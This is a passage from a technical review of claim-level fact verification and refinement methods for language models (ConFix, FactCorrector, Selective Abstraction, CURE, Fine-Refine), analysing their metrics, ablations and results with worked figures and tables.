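Here |Bₖ| is the number of responses in group k. A low value means that confidence is about right on average, but it doesn't show that the model gives false claims lower confidence than true ones. Suppose a response has one true and one false claim, both relevant, and the model gives the true one a confidence of 0 and the false one a confidence of 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the response adds no error to the score, even though a refiner guided by this confidence would rewrite the true claim and keep the false one.

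Their correction method, ConFix, depends on the model doubting the right claims:

1. It calculates the average confidence of the claims in a response and puts those below the average in a low-confidence group.
2. For each low-confidence claim, the model identifies the details that may be changed.
3. The model rewrites those details using the high-confidence claims as reference, or answers that there is no error.
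4. It accepts the new version if its own confidence has risen. Otherwise it tries again, up to a set limit.

None of the steps uses outside evidence. The table shows how well the models detected false claims and how GPT-4 rated the revisions against the originals.

| Model | False claims detected | Detections that were right | Claims revised | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 87.9% | 108 | 46.3% | 29.6% |
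| Llama-2-13b | 30.6% | 77.5% | 418 | 53.4% | 27.1% |
| Vicuna-13b | 8.5% | 77.7% | 83 | 49.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama-2-7b | 13.4% | 67.9% | 207 | 6.8% | 80.7% |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.15% | 99.9% | 2 | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Every model missed most of its false claims, and Vicuna-7b missed nearly all of them. The models rarely flagged true claims as false, doing so for about 5% or less of them, as calculated from the published figures. A model that checks itself this way accepts too many claims, so its failure to flag a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

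GPT-3.5's revisions improved about 50 claims and worsened 32, but it left 86% of the false claims untouched. Poorly matched confidence, which Yuan and colleagues blame for Llama-2-7b's failure, can't be the whole explanation. If the model revised the claims it had flagged, only about 67 of the 207 were true, yet 167 revisions made the claim worse. At least 100 of those 167 must then have been to claims that were already false, so the model was also a poor refiner.

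These models date from 2023. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or listing every animal named in a passage, so that a program could mark each number or word as right or wrong. It then measured how often a model was more confident about a right number or word than about a wrong one in the same answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7. Confidence was a better guide to whether whole lines were right than to whether single numbers or words were.

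When the models reasoned before answering, they were much more accurate, but the score for ranking right units above wrong ones fell by 23%. Calculations differ from facts about the world, and a model may be able to identify the birthdays it is unsure of even if it can't identify the multiplication it got wrong. Still, the result suggests that more accurate models may have more trouble detecting their own errors.

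### What controls the noise

Fine-grained feedback shows the refiner where to look, but it flags some correct claims and misses some errors. Its accuracy depends most on the evidence available to the verifier. A verifier with the right passage can still misread it, but one that relies on the knowledge of the model that wrote the response will tend to repeat that model's mistakes.

Some of the noise in the verdicts is random. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 identical requests a second time, the verdict changed in 20 cases, although they had set the model to answer deterministically. A system could check each claim twice and act only where the verdicts agree. Repeating the check doesn't remove errors that recur, such as a missing passage or a claim that names the wrong person.

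A stricter threshold for marking a claim as refuted, such as requiring an explicit contradiction, reduces false alarms but leaves more false claims unmarked. The overturned verdicts in Pavlíček and colleagues' system show that a strict rule can also discard correct judgements. By the break-even condition above, the threshold should be stricter for better drafts.

Verifiers are hard to measure because the test labels can be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and mistaken labels in standard fact-checking tests, even after the researchers had removed unverifiable statements. A developer choosing a verifier for correction would learn more from its detection and false-alarm rates on a sample of the refiner's own drafts than from one accuracy figure on a public test. That sample has to be large when the drafts are good. If 99% of the claims are true, a sample of 1,000 contains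 only about ten false ones, too few to measure the detection rate precisely.

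## Correcting, deleting or weakening a claim that fails

Premise 6 requires the refiner to repair false claims and keep true ones. A correct verdict gives it only part of what it needs, because neither "refuted" nor "not enough information" supplies the truth. Suppose a response contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1987", but the museum really opened in 1984. A system can treat the sentence in five ways:

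| Option | What the reader sees | What the system needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | "The museum opened in 1984." | Evidence that gives the right year | The refiner takes a wrong year from the evidence |
| Delete | Nothing | A verdict | A false alarm removes a true claim |
| Weaken | "The museum opened in the 1980s." | A vaguer version that is true | The museum opened in 1991, so the claim is still false |
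| Mark as uncertain | "The museum opened in 1987 (confidence 30%)." | Confidence that is lower for false claims | The reader remembers the wrong year |
| Leave out from the start | Nothing | A model that can tell which of its claims are doubtful | The model states an error it is sure of |

The best choice depends on why the claim failed. A passage that refutes a claim often contains the correct detail. For example, a list of the twelve clubs in the 2012 Campeonato Baiano lets the refiner replace "16" with "12". If the verifier found no relevant passage, any replacement would be a guess. Deleting the claim risks removing a true one, because most unresolved claims in a good draft are true. Weakening the claim or marking it as uncertain keeps some of its information.

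### Replacing a claim with evidence

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, combine replacement with deletion. Their system uses FactReasoner, the verifier that shares passages between claims, and works in a loop:

1. FactReasoner estimates the probability that each claim is true. A claim above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one at exactly 0.5 as unverified.
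2. The refiner receives the response, the false claims, every passage linked to them, and the unverified claims.
3. It corrects the false claims and removes the unverified ones.
4. FactReasoner scores the new text. The system keeps it only if factual precision has risen, and stops when precision reaches a target or no longer improves.

The main test used 200 questions from VELI5, a collection based on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table compares FactCorrector's precision with that of two simpler methods. In one, the model rewrote the answer from memory, and in the other it rewrote the answer using passages retrieved for the question as a whole.

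| Model | Original answer | FactCorrector | From memory | Passages for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Checking each claim added little for the first two models, and Granite did slightly better when it rewrote from memory. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training. On biographies, rewriting from memory lowered precision with two of the four models, while FactCorrector raised it with all four. In every test the model that ran the correction also scored the result, so a mistaken verdict could cause a bad edit and also lead the model to score that edit as a success.

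A third test used history answers that were at least about 89% accurate to begin with. Each competing method lowered precision with at least two of the four models. FactCorrector never did, but a drop was unlikely because step 4 discards any rewrite that doesn't improve the system's own score.

FactCorrector's results were less favourable in a small human study of 30 answers, which had an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones each. It corrected 67.4% of the false claims, but 27.7% of the true claims were lost in the rewrite. On average, it therefore corrected about 1.6 false claims per answer and lost about 1.2 true ones. The rule that removes unverified claims may explain some of the losses.

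Conflicting evidence can also lead a system to damage true claims. In another experiment, the system received 100 true claims, each with some passages that supported it and some that contradicted it. It should have changed none of them. A judge model found that the meaning had stayed the same in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama.

### Why deletion flatters precision

A refiner can raise factual precision by removing text. If 6 of 8 claims are supported, precision is 75%. Deleting the two unsupported claims and three of the supported ones raises it to 100%, but the reader gets half as many supported claims.

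A score that also measures recall can penalise this. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the number of all claims and K the number of true claims that a good answer should contain. Then

precision P = S/n

recall up to K claims R = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is high only when precision and recall are both high. For the eight-claim answer it gives:

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K, K = 6 | F1@K, K = 8 |
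|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Two failures deleted | 6 of 6 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Two failures and three true claims deleted | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Two failures corrected | 8 of 8 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The protection depends on K. With K = 6, deleting the failures scores as well as correcting them, and with K = 3, even the three-claim answer would get a perfect score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in a response. But FactCorrector's rule for accepting a rewrite uses only precision, so it would accept the three-claim version.

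In the human study, the average answer goes from 4.4 true claims out of 6.7 to about 4.7 out of 5.5, if we assume that the lost true claims disappeared, the uncorrected false ones stayed false, and the rewrite added nothing new. Precision rises from 66% to 86%, although the answer contains only about 0.3 more true claims.

In the main test, FactCorrector's recall rose with all four models, so its gains in precision did not come from deletion alone. But recall up to K doesn't show whether an answer kept the claims the user needed, as in the kidney bean example.

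### Making a claim less specific

F1@K also treats "in the 1980s" and "in 1984" as equal, since each is one supported claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the difference. Their measure is based on how far a claim narrows down the things it could describe:

I = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Changing "London" to "England" keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

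The Selective Abstraction method uses no outside evidence. The model splits its response into claims and gives its confidence in each. For every claim with confidence below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. A doubtful birth date of 24 July 1897 could become July 1897, then 1897, then the 1890s. The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if none qualifies. The model then joins the resulting claims into a new text.

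Goren and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept. They summarised each curve by the area under it, and a smaller area means fewer errors for the same information. On GPT-5.2's biographies, the area was 11.6 when the system deleted doubtful claims and 7.5 when it weakened them. Across five models, weakening claims instead of deleting them reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, a set of questions from 38 subjects. The reduction was only 7% to 8% compared with letting the model freely revise each doubtful claim, so writing an ordered series of versions helps less than choosing to weaken claims at all.

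Working claim by claim also did better than asking the model to revise its whole response. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was 11 percentage points lower with the claim-by-claim method on biographies and 4 points lower on LongFact. But GPT-5.2 did equally well either way on LongFact, and gpt-oss-20b did slightly better when it revised the whole response.

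The comparison is somewhat unfair to deletion, because the measure also counts the information in false claims. Removing a false birthplace lowers the score as much as removing a true one, even though the false one had no value to the reader.

Weakening works best when a single detail overstates an otherwise true claim. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Without the word "first", the claim would have been true. Weakening can't help when the model is confident in its error, because its confidence never falls below the threshold for weakening the claim.

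### Deciding what to state

A model can also score its claims before it writes the final answer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the claims it might make, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. Their system, CURE, drops the claims below a threshold, writes the answer from the rest and prints the confidence beside each remaining claim.

One stage of the training rewards the model for the claims it lists. A true claim earns 1 − ε and a false one costs ε, where ε is a penalty that Liu and Wang set to 0.6. If a claim is true with probability p, its expected reward is

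p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε

A claim is therefore worth stating only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The penalty for a false claim should depend on the stakes. If stating a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as stating the right one does good, a dose is worth stating only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

The share of supported claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. These gains are approximate because Liu and Wang counted the claims that CURE itself listed, but used a separate program to extract the original model's claims. The printed confidences are a weaker result, and a reader who relied on them would often doubt the wrong claim. On FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, a true claim received a higher confidence than a false one in about two thirds of comparisons, compared with half for guessing.

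*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Calibration-Aware Generation, in which the model makes the decision even earlier. It labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers checked the claims in each step against search results and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers without the unreliable material.

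With Qwen3-14B, average precision on five tests rose from 62.7% to 72.5%, while recall fell from 79.9% to 78.8%. F1@K rose from 67.5 to 73.1. When the model instead refused whole questions it was likely to get wrong, F1@K fell to 44.2, which shows that a decision about the whole response can discard much correct content.

The trained model's answers were also 61% shorter, yet recall hardly changed. Recall does not rise once an answer has K supported claims, so the missing text could have been padding and errors, or true claims beyond the first K.

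Leaving out doubtful claims can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so retrieving evidence helps far more where good evidence is available. On biographies, the training raised Qwen3-14B's F1@K from 43.5 to 54.7, while giving the untrained model retrieved evidence raised it to 87.6. Combining the two raised it to 89.9.

### Whether refiners follow correct feedback

Even with good evidence, a refiner may not make the change. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with known answers. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The answering model could try up to ten times.

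Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. The researchers classified the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, they attributed about 72% of these errors to resistance, meaning the feedback was clear and correct but the model did not act on it. Across four tests, the figure ranged from 63% to 100%.

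They could not find the cause of the resistance. It was not linked to the model's confidence, how well known the subject was, or the number of reasoning steps, and different models kept failing on different questions. Making a model discard answers it had already tried helped but did not close the gap.

"Resistance" is probably too strong a word for some of these failures. Because the feedback did not include the right answer, a model could accept that it was wrong and still be unable to find it. A refiner with a passage that gives the museum's opening year has an easier task.

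Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, varied how much the feedback revealed. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good answers, for example by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect. Two models then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
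|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini needed little help, perhaps partly because it had inserted the errors itself. Telling Qwen how to fix an error helped much more than telling it where the error was, which supports giving the refiner the evidence along with the verdict. Even with instructions for the fix, Qwen left about one error in five uncorrected.

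A model may accept a correction without fully carrying it through. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that all 14 models tested recognised a revision of medical knowledge more often than they fully incorporated it. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 90.8% for recognition and 58.5% for full incorporation.

Some refiners barely respond to feedback. In exact-length writing tests by Jiang and colleagues, one Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's instruction was to cut ten words or add twenty. In failed runs, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Removing the earlier conversation changed how often they stopped repeating drafts, but did not reliably improve the final result.

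Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found similar repetition in a test of 16 recent models. Some revisions fixed every problem named in the feedback but broke a requirement that the previous version had met. Models also differed more in their ability to use feedback than their first attempts would suggest. On one set of programming problems, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart when each made five independent attempts. The gap grew to 51.7 points when the models received details of the failed tests after each attempt.

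Comparing whole responses may not show whether a correction worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error with feedback but not without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the corrected response in only 54.6% of them, partly because it favoured changes of style. A more direct test is to recheck the edited claim, along with the claims that passed before the rewrite.

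## Fine-Refine: the method and its test

Fine-Refine, the system Chen and colleagues built to apply this argument, uses one small model for almost every step. The model writes the first response, splits it into claims, judges them and rewrites the text, so the results depend on all six premises at once.

### One round of refinement

A round has six steps:

1. Split: the model lists the claims in the response, guided by two worked examples that share words with it.
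2. Retrieve: a search program takes the dialogue and one claim as its query and returns the four Wikipedia passages closest in meaning. It does this for every claim.
3. Label: the model reads the claim, the dialogue and the passages, reasons step by step, and answers "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". The system keeps only the label, because the reasoning would make the feedback long and add errors of its own.
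4. Score fluency: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, measures how natural each claim sounds.
5. Join: the system puts the claims, labels and fluency scores into one feedback text.
6. Rewrite: the model writes a new response using the feedback.

The next round starts again from step 1 with the new response, and the main test ran three rounds. In the notation used above for Self-Refine, with d for the dialogue and Sₜ for the feedback text, step 6 is

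yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, d, yₜ, Sₜ)

The formula does not include the Wikipedia passages. A refiner given "16 teams took part: refutes" therefore has to produce the right number without them, even if the number appears in the passages the verifier used. This may be why the corrected football answer kept the wrong number of teams. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, one of the models used to test Fine-Refine, fixed far more errors when the feedback included the remedy, so passing on the passages would be an obvious improvement.

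The fluency score is based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of m words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Fine-Refine turns the perplexity qᵢ of each claim into a score:

eᵢ = 1 − (qᵢ − min q) / (max q − min q + ε)

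The minimum and maximum are those of the claims in one response, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a response has three claims, with perplexities of 20, 30 and 60, they score 1, 0.75 and 0.

This is a poor measure of how well the response reads. The least fluent claim always scores about 0, even if it is good English, and a response with two claims nearly always gets one score of 1 and one of 0. Also, GPT-2 processes the splitter's wording of each claim, which may differ from the wording in the response.

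Labeling the claims takes most of the computation. A response has 8.22 claims on average and each needs one verification call, so three rounds take about 25 calls if the number of claims stays the same. Splitting and rewriting add two calls per round, bringing the total to about 31. The later rounds contribute little. Qwen3-8B's factual score on one dataset rose from 73.22 to 79.39 in the first round, 80.74 in the second and 80.85 in the third, so the last round's eight or so verification calls raised the score by 0.11 points.

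### The test and its scores

The test used two collections of conversations. HybriDialogue, in which people look up information over several turns, supplied 1,111 turns from 243 dialogues, and OpendialKG supplied 1,973. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote and refined the responses.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation*, had defined the two factual measures a year earlier:

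dialogue fact score = supported claims / (supported + refuted claims)

unverifiable share = claims with not enough information / all claims

The scorer in that paper is Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the ones being tested. It uses the names in each claim and the dialogue to find Wikipedia pages, then checks the claim against them. Opinions and questions count as unverifiable, so a question like "Do you like her?" raises the second measure as much as an invented film title does.

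The table gives the dialogue fact score, with the unverifiable share in brackets. Self-Refine and Fine-Refine both ran for three rounds.

| Dataset and model | Draft | Self-Refine | Fine-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral-7B | 77.41 (50.28) | 79.65 (63.10) | 80.62 (45.97) |
| HybriDialogue, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.74 (50.56) | 81.73 (61.18) | 85.89 (41.62) |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen3-8B | 73.22 (54.26) | 75.66 (61.99) | 80.85 (48.37) |
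| OpendialKG, Mistral-7B | 86.79 (49.60) | 77.12 (59.20) | 86.81 (46.52) |
| OpendialKG, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.00 (46.27) | 88.83 (48.91) | 88.84 (36.51) |
| OpendialKG, Qwen3-8B | 84.16 (59.36) | 85.14 (60.65) | 87.91 (56.99) |

Chen and colleagues lead with a gain of 7.63 points, the improvement of Qwen3-8B over its own draft on HybriDialogue. The gain over Self-Refine in the same row, 5.19 points, is more relevant to the argument about units because Self-Refine also received a factual judgement from the same verifier and passages. Across the six rows, the advantage over Self-Refine ranges from 0.01 to 9.69 points. The largest advantage is misleading because it comes from Self-Refine having made Mistral-7B's drafts on OpendialKG worse.

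The fact score leaves out about half of all claims, because the scorer could not verify them. If the fact score and the verifiable share apply to the same pool of claims, multiplying them gives the share of all claims that are supported, and the rest of the verifiable claims are refuted. Each cell below gives supported and then refuted claims, as percentages of all claims.

| Dataset and model | Draft | Self-Refine | Fine-Refine |
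|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral-7B | 38.5 / 11.2 | 29.4 / 7.5 | 43.6 / 10.5 |
| HybriDialogue, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 / 10.0 | 31.7 / 7.1 | 50.1 / 8.2 |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen3-8B | 33.5 / 12.2 | 28.8 / 9.3 | 41.7 / 9.9 |
| OpendialKG, Mistral-7B | 43.7 / 6.7 | 31.5 / 9.3 | 46.4 / 7.1 |
| OpendialKG, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7 / 8.1 | 45.4 / 5.7 | 56.4 / 7.1 |
| OpendialKG, Qwen3-8B | 34.2 / 6.4 | 33.5 / 5.8 | 37.8 / 5.2 |

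Fine-Refine has the highest share of claims supported by Wikipedia in every row. But in four of the six rows, it also has a higher share of refuted claims than Self-Refine.

The refiner could have achieved that result by replacing vague or unsupported statements with true ones, which would be a real improvement, or by simply cutting opinions, questions and unsupported claims. The number of claims in the final responses would help distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only one average, 8.22.

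The paper also compares Fine-Refine with two systems that retrieve evidence before writing, G-Retriever and Self-RAG. Both run on Llama-2-7B, an older model. On OpendialKG they score 84.79 and 84.06, lower than Mistral-7B's unrefined draft at 86.79. A better comparison would give the newer models the same passages before they write their first response. If that worked equally well, most of the 31 calls would be unnecessary.

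### What the ablation isolates

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter. This one comes closer than the main results to testing the effect of the unit of feedback, because all its versions use the same framework and run for one round.

| Dataset and model | Draft | Response only | Fluency scores only | Factual labels only | Full Fine-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybriDialogue, Mistral-7B | 77.41 | 77.87 | 76.75 | 79.08 | 78.99 |
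| HybriDialogue, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.74 | 81.28 | 81.78 | 83.40 | 83.21 |
| HybriDialogue, Qwen3-8B | 73.22 | 74.36 | 74.34 | 79.42 | 79.39 |
| OpendialKG, Mistral-7B | 86.79 | 85.77 | 86.77 | 86.90 | 86.31 |
| OpendialKG, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.00 | 85.33 | 86.49 | 87.76 | 87.53 |
| OpendialKG, Qwen3-8B | 84.16 | 84.40 | 84.62 | 86.84 | 87.36 |

Full Fine-Refine beats the response-only version in every row, by 0.54 to 5.03 points. Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but by a rough calculation that treats claims as independent, chance could explain differences of up to about 1.6 points on HybriDialogue and 1.1 on OpendialKG. Both of Mistral-7B's differences fall within those margins, Llama's on HybriDialogue is just outside, and Qwen's are well outside.

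This comparison may not isolate the effect of the unit of feedback. The paper describes the feedback in the response-only version only as "without atomic units decomposition" and contrasts it with versions that "incorporate factual verification", which suggests that the refiner received no factual verdict. If so, the comparison changes two things at once, since full Fine-Refine both splits the response and checks it against Wikipedia.

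The fluency-only version helps separate the two. Its feedback presumably lists the claims too, but without factual labels. On average, it scores only 0.3 points above the response-only version. The version with factual labels scores 2.4 points above it. Splitting a response therefore does little by itself, and nearly all the benefit comes from the factual labels. The experiment doesn't show whether one factual label on the whole response, based on the same passages, would have done as well.

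Self-Refine with the added factual judgement is the closest to that missing version, but it differs from Fine-Refine in other ways. Its feedback also covers qualities such as coherence and fluency, and revising for these qualities may add opinions and questions. That would explain why Self-Refine raised the unverifiable share in all six rows of the main results.

Fine-Refine also malfunctioned with Qwen3-8B. The first-round collapse on HybriDialogue happened on OpendialKG as well, where the fact score fell from 84.16 to 74.47, the unverifiable share rose to 76.48%, and the naturalness score dropped from 2.97 to 1.33 on a scale of about 1 to 3. Madaan and colleagues saw a similar problem with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model than those in their main tests. It often failed to write feedback in the required format, and when asked to refine a response, it repeated the old one or invented a conversation.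 Qwen3-8B may have done the same, though Chen and colleagues do not discuss the cause.

The collapse makes the comparison less fair to Self-Refine, which in effect lost one of its three rounds. The lost round doesn't explain the whole gap, because Fine-Refine scored 79.39 on HybriDialogue after one round, while Self-Refine scored 75.66 after three. But if later prompts still contained the broken draft, as they do in the original version of Self-Refine, that draft may also have limited the improvement in later rounds.

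### How noisy the claim labels are

Chen and colleagues criticise response-level feedback as noisy but never measure the noise in their own feedback. *FineDialFact*, a test by mostly the same researchers, gives a good idea of it. People labelled 500 claims from each of the same two datasets, and *FineDialFact* reports how often various models agreed with their labels. Two of the models are also in the Fine-Refine test. The last column is not in the paper but follows from its accuracy and recall figures.

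| Verifier, reasoning step by step | Dataset | Correct labels | Refuted claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | HybriDialogue | 62.8% | 22 of 55 |
| Mistral-7B | OpendialKG | 72.0% | 23 of 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HybriDialogue | 70.4% | 3 of 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpendialKG | 71.6% | 3 of 42 |

A verifier that always answered "not enough information" would have been right on 53% and 52% of the claims. Llama-3.1-8B has the higher accuracy on HybriDialogue, but it almost never labels a false claim as false.

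Llama gained 6.15 points over its draft on HybriDialogue, nearly as much as Qwen, although the feedback its refiner received probably identified very few of the false claims. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of why fine-grained feedback works. The label "not enough information" may account for most of the gain. Llama's share of unverifiable claims fell by 9 to 10 points on both datasets, much more than the other models', which would happen if the refiner dropped or replaced claims that carried that label. If some of those claims were false, the fact score would rise as well.

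The inference is not certain, because the two studies may have used different prompts and the *FineDialFact* claims come partly from larger models and from people. There are also few refuted claims. Qwen3-8B was not among the models tested, so the accuracy of the labels behind the headline result is unknown. The larger Qwen3-32B was right on 76.0% and 87.2% of claims. The best system in the published version of *FineDialFact* reached an F1 score of only 0.74 on HybriDialogue.

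Splitting adds some noise too. Two annotators rated the lists Llama produced when it split 100 HybriDialogue responses. They gave 1 for a good list, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a bad one, and the average was 0.883. One of the bad lists turned a sentence about the BBC's regional channels into fragments such as "BBC One Scotland". Such a fragment is neither true nor false, so a verifier would probably label it "not enough information", and the refiner might then delete the channel from the answer.

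The scorer makes mistakes as well. In the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, its labels matched human ones on 78 of 100 samples from each dataset, close to the rate at which two people agreed (76% and 81%). That is respectable for comparing ordinary responses. Fine-Refine's output is harder to score fairly, because the method and the scorer both check short claims against Wikipedia and use the same three labels. If the feedback leads the refiner to prefer statements that match a Wikipedia sentence, its answers will score well whether or not they have become more useful. The scorer uses a different model and search method, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

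None of these scores measures whether refinement preserved the true claims in the draft. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had people check this for FactCorrector and found that it fully preserved only 60.9% of them. Fine-Refine needs the same kind of check, since its refiners are small and work without the evidence.

Larger refiners might do better. In tests by Lee and colleagues, open-weight models with fewer than 70 billion parameters persistently failed to use feedback even when it identified the faulty parts, while larger ones produced nearly perfect responses within five turns. All three models in the Fine-Refine test are far smaller than that, so the results may understate how much claim-level feedback can help, though a larger model may also need the feedback less.

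### Factuality and naturalness

Fine-Refine made the responses less natural in all six combinations of model and dataset, and made them fit the conversation slightly less well. For example, the naturalness of Mistral-7B's responses on HybriDialogue fell by 5.9%, from 2.948 to 2.775. Chen and colleagues consider the trade-off acceptable because a factual error can mislead the user, while a stiff sentence is only a small annoyance.

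That is a reasonable view when the facts improve, but naturalness fell most where the facts hardly improved. On OpendialKG, Mistral-7B's naturalness score fell 9.8%, from 2.914 to 2.627, while its fact score rose by 0.02 points. The method was not worth the loss of naturalness there unless the three-point fall in the unverifiable share matters a great deal.

Self-Refine lowered naturalness by similar amounts, so part of the loss comes from repeated rewriting in general. The fluency scores, which were meant to limit the loss, had little effect. After one round, full Fine-Refine was at most 0.06 points more natural than the version with factual labels only, and with Qwen3-8B it was slightly less natural. The judge of naturalness, Gemma3-27B, is imprecise. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.33 on one standard set of conversations and 0.47 on another, while people's ratings correlated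 with each other at 0.47 and 0.49 respectively.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a conversation about decans, the 36 groups of stars that ancient Egyptian astronomers used. After an explanation of what decans are, the user asks, "How many signs are there?" Qwen3-8B answers that there are 36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars. The system splits this into two claims:

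- Speaker B says there are 36 signs in the decan. (False, fluency 0)
- Speaker B says each sign represents a group of stars. (True, fluency 1)

The refined answer is "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars." The fact score rises from 0.5 to 1, but naturalness falls from 2.56 to 2.02 and the score for fitting the conversation falls from 2.99 to 2.04. Chen and colleagues attribute both drops to removing the hallucinated part, and take them as a sign that factuality and quality conflict.

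The example supports a narrower conclusion. The correction kept the number 36 and changed only a noun. "Signs in the decan" is wrong, since a decan is one of the 36 groups, but a user who had just read the explanation would have learned the right number from either answer. The new answer probably fits the conversation less well because it drops the user's word "signs" without saying why. "There are 36, and each group of stars is called a decan" would have been true and natural. The loss of quality therefore looks more like clumsy editing than a necessary result of being accurate. The fluency scores don't help settle this, because both claims are ordinary sentences and one of them had to get 0.

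Strict labels can also make a conversation stiffer. In an example from *FineDialFact*, a speaker says the Stade de France holds 80,000 people. The annotators marked this refuted because Wikipedia gives a capacity of 80,698. A refiner that follows such labels will replace every round number with an exact one, which is right for a reference work but odd in a chat. Qwen3-32B accepted the round figure under one prompt and rejected it under another.

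A second trade-off, between factuality and informativeness, may matter more to users. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models that let users set the required level of factuality with each question. Chen and colleagues (2025) report a clear case of the trade-off. GA-DRG, a system that supplies the model with a graph of related facts, had the highest fact score on OpendialKG, at 87.73, but human raters gave it the lowest score for informativeness, 0.60 out of 2. A plain chatbot with a fact score of 70.91 got 1.11. Chen and colleagues did not have people rate Fine-Refine's responses for informativeness, so some of its gains may come from answers that tell the user less.

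## Other experiments that compare coarse and fine feedback

Fine-Refine's ablation probably changed more than the unit of feedback. A cleaner experiment would give the same refiner either one verifier's separate verdicts or a single summary of those verdicts. Five other studies compare kinds of feedback, and one, mostly about translation, comes close to this design.

### One detector, three kinds of feedback

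The researchers behind *LLMRefine* trained a model to list the errors in a text, with the location, type and severity of each. They then turned the same list into three kinds of feedback. In their example, a Chinese speaker complains of waiting an hour and a half for a meal, and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, translates this as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half." The refiner, also PaLM 2, then receives one of these comments:

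- The translation contains errors.
- The translation scores 80 out of 100.
- "A meal had been waiting" is a major mistranslation error.

In a fourth condition, the prompt asks only for a better translation. The table covers the texts in which the detector found an error. The translation scores come from MetricX, a trained model that compares a translation with a human one. The last two rows use ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text.

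| Test and number of texts | Draft | Request to improve | Bare verdict | Score | Located errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2022 (407) | 66.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 (329) | 65.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 68.2 |
| English to German, 2022 (465) | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
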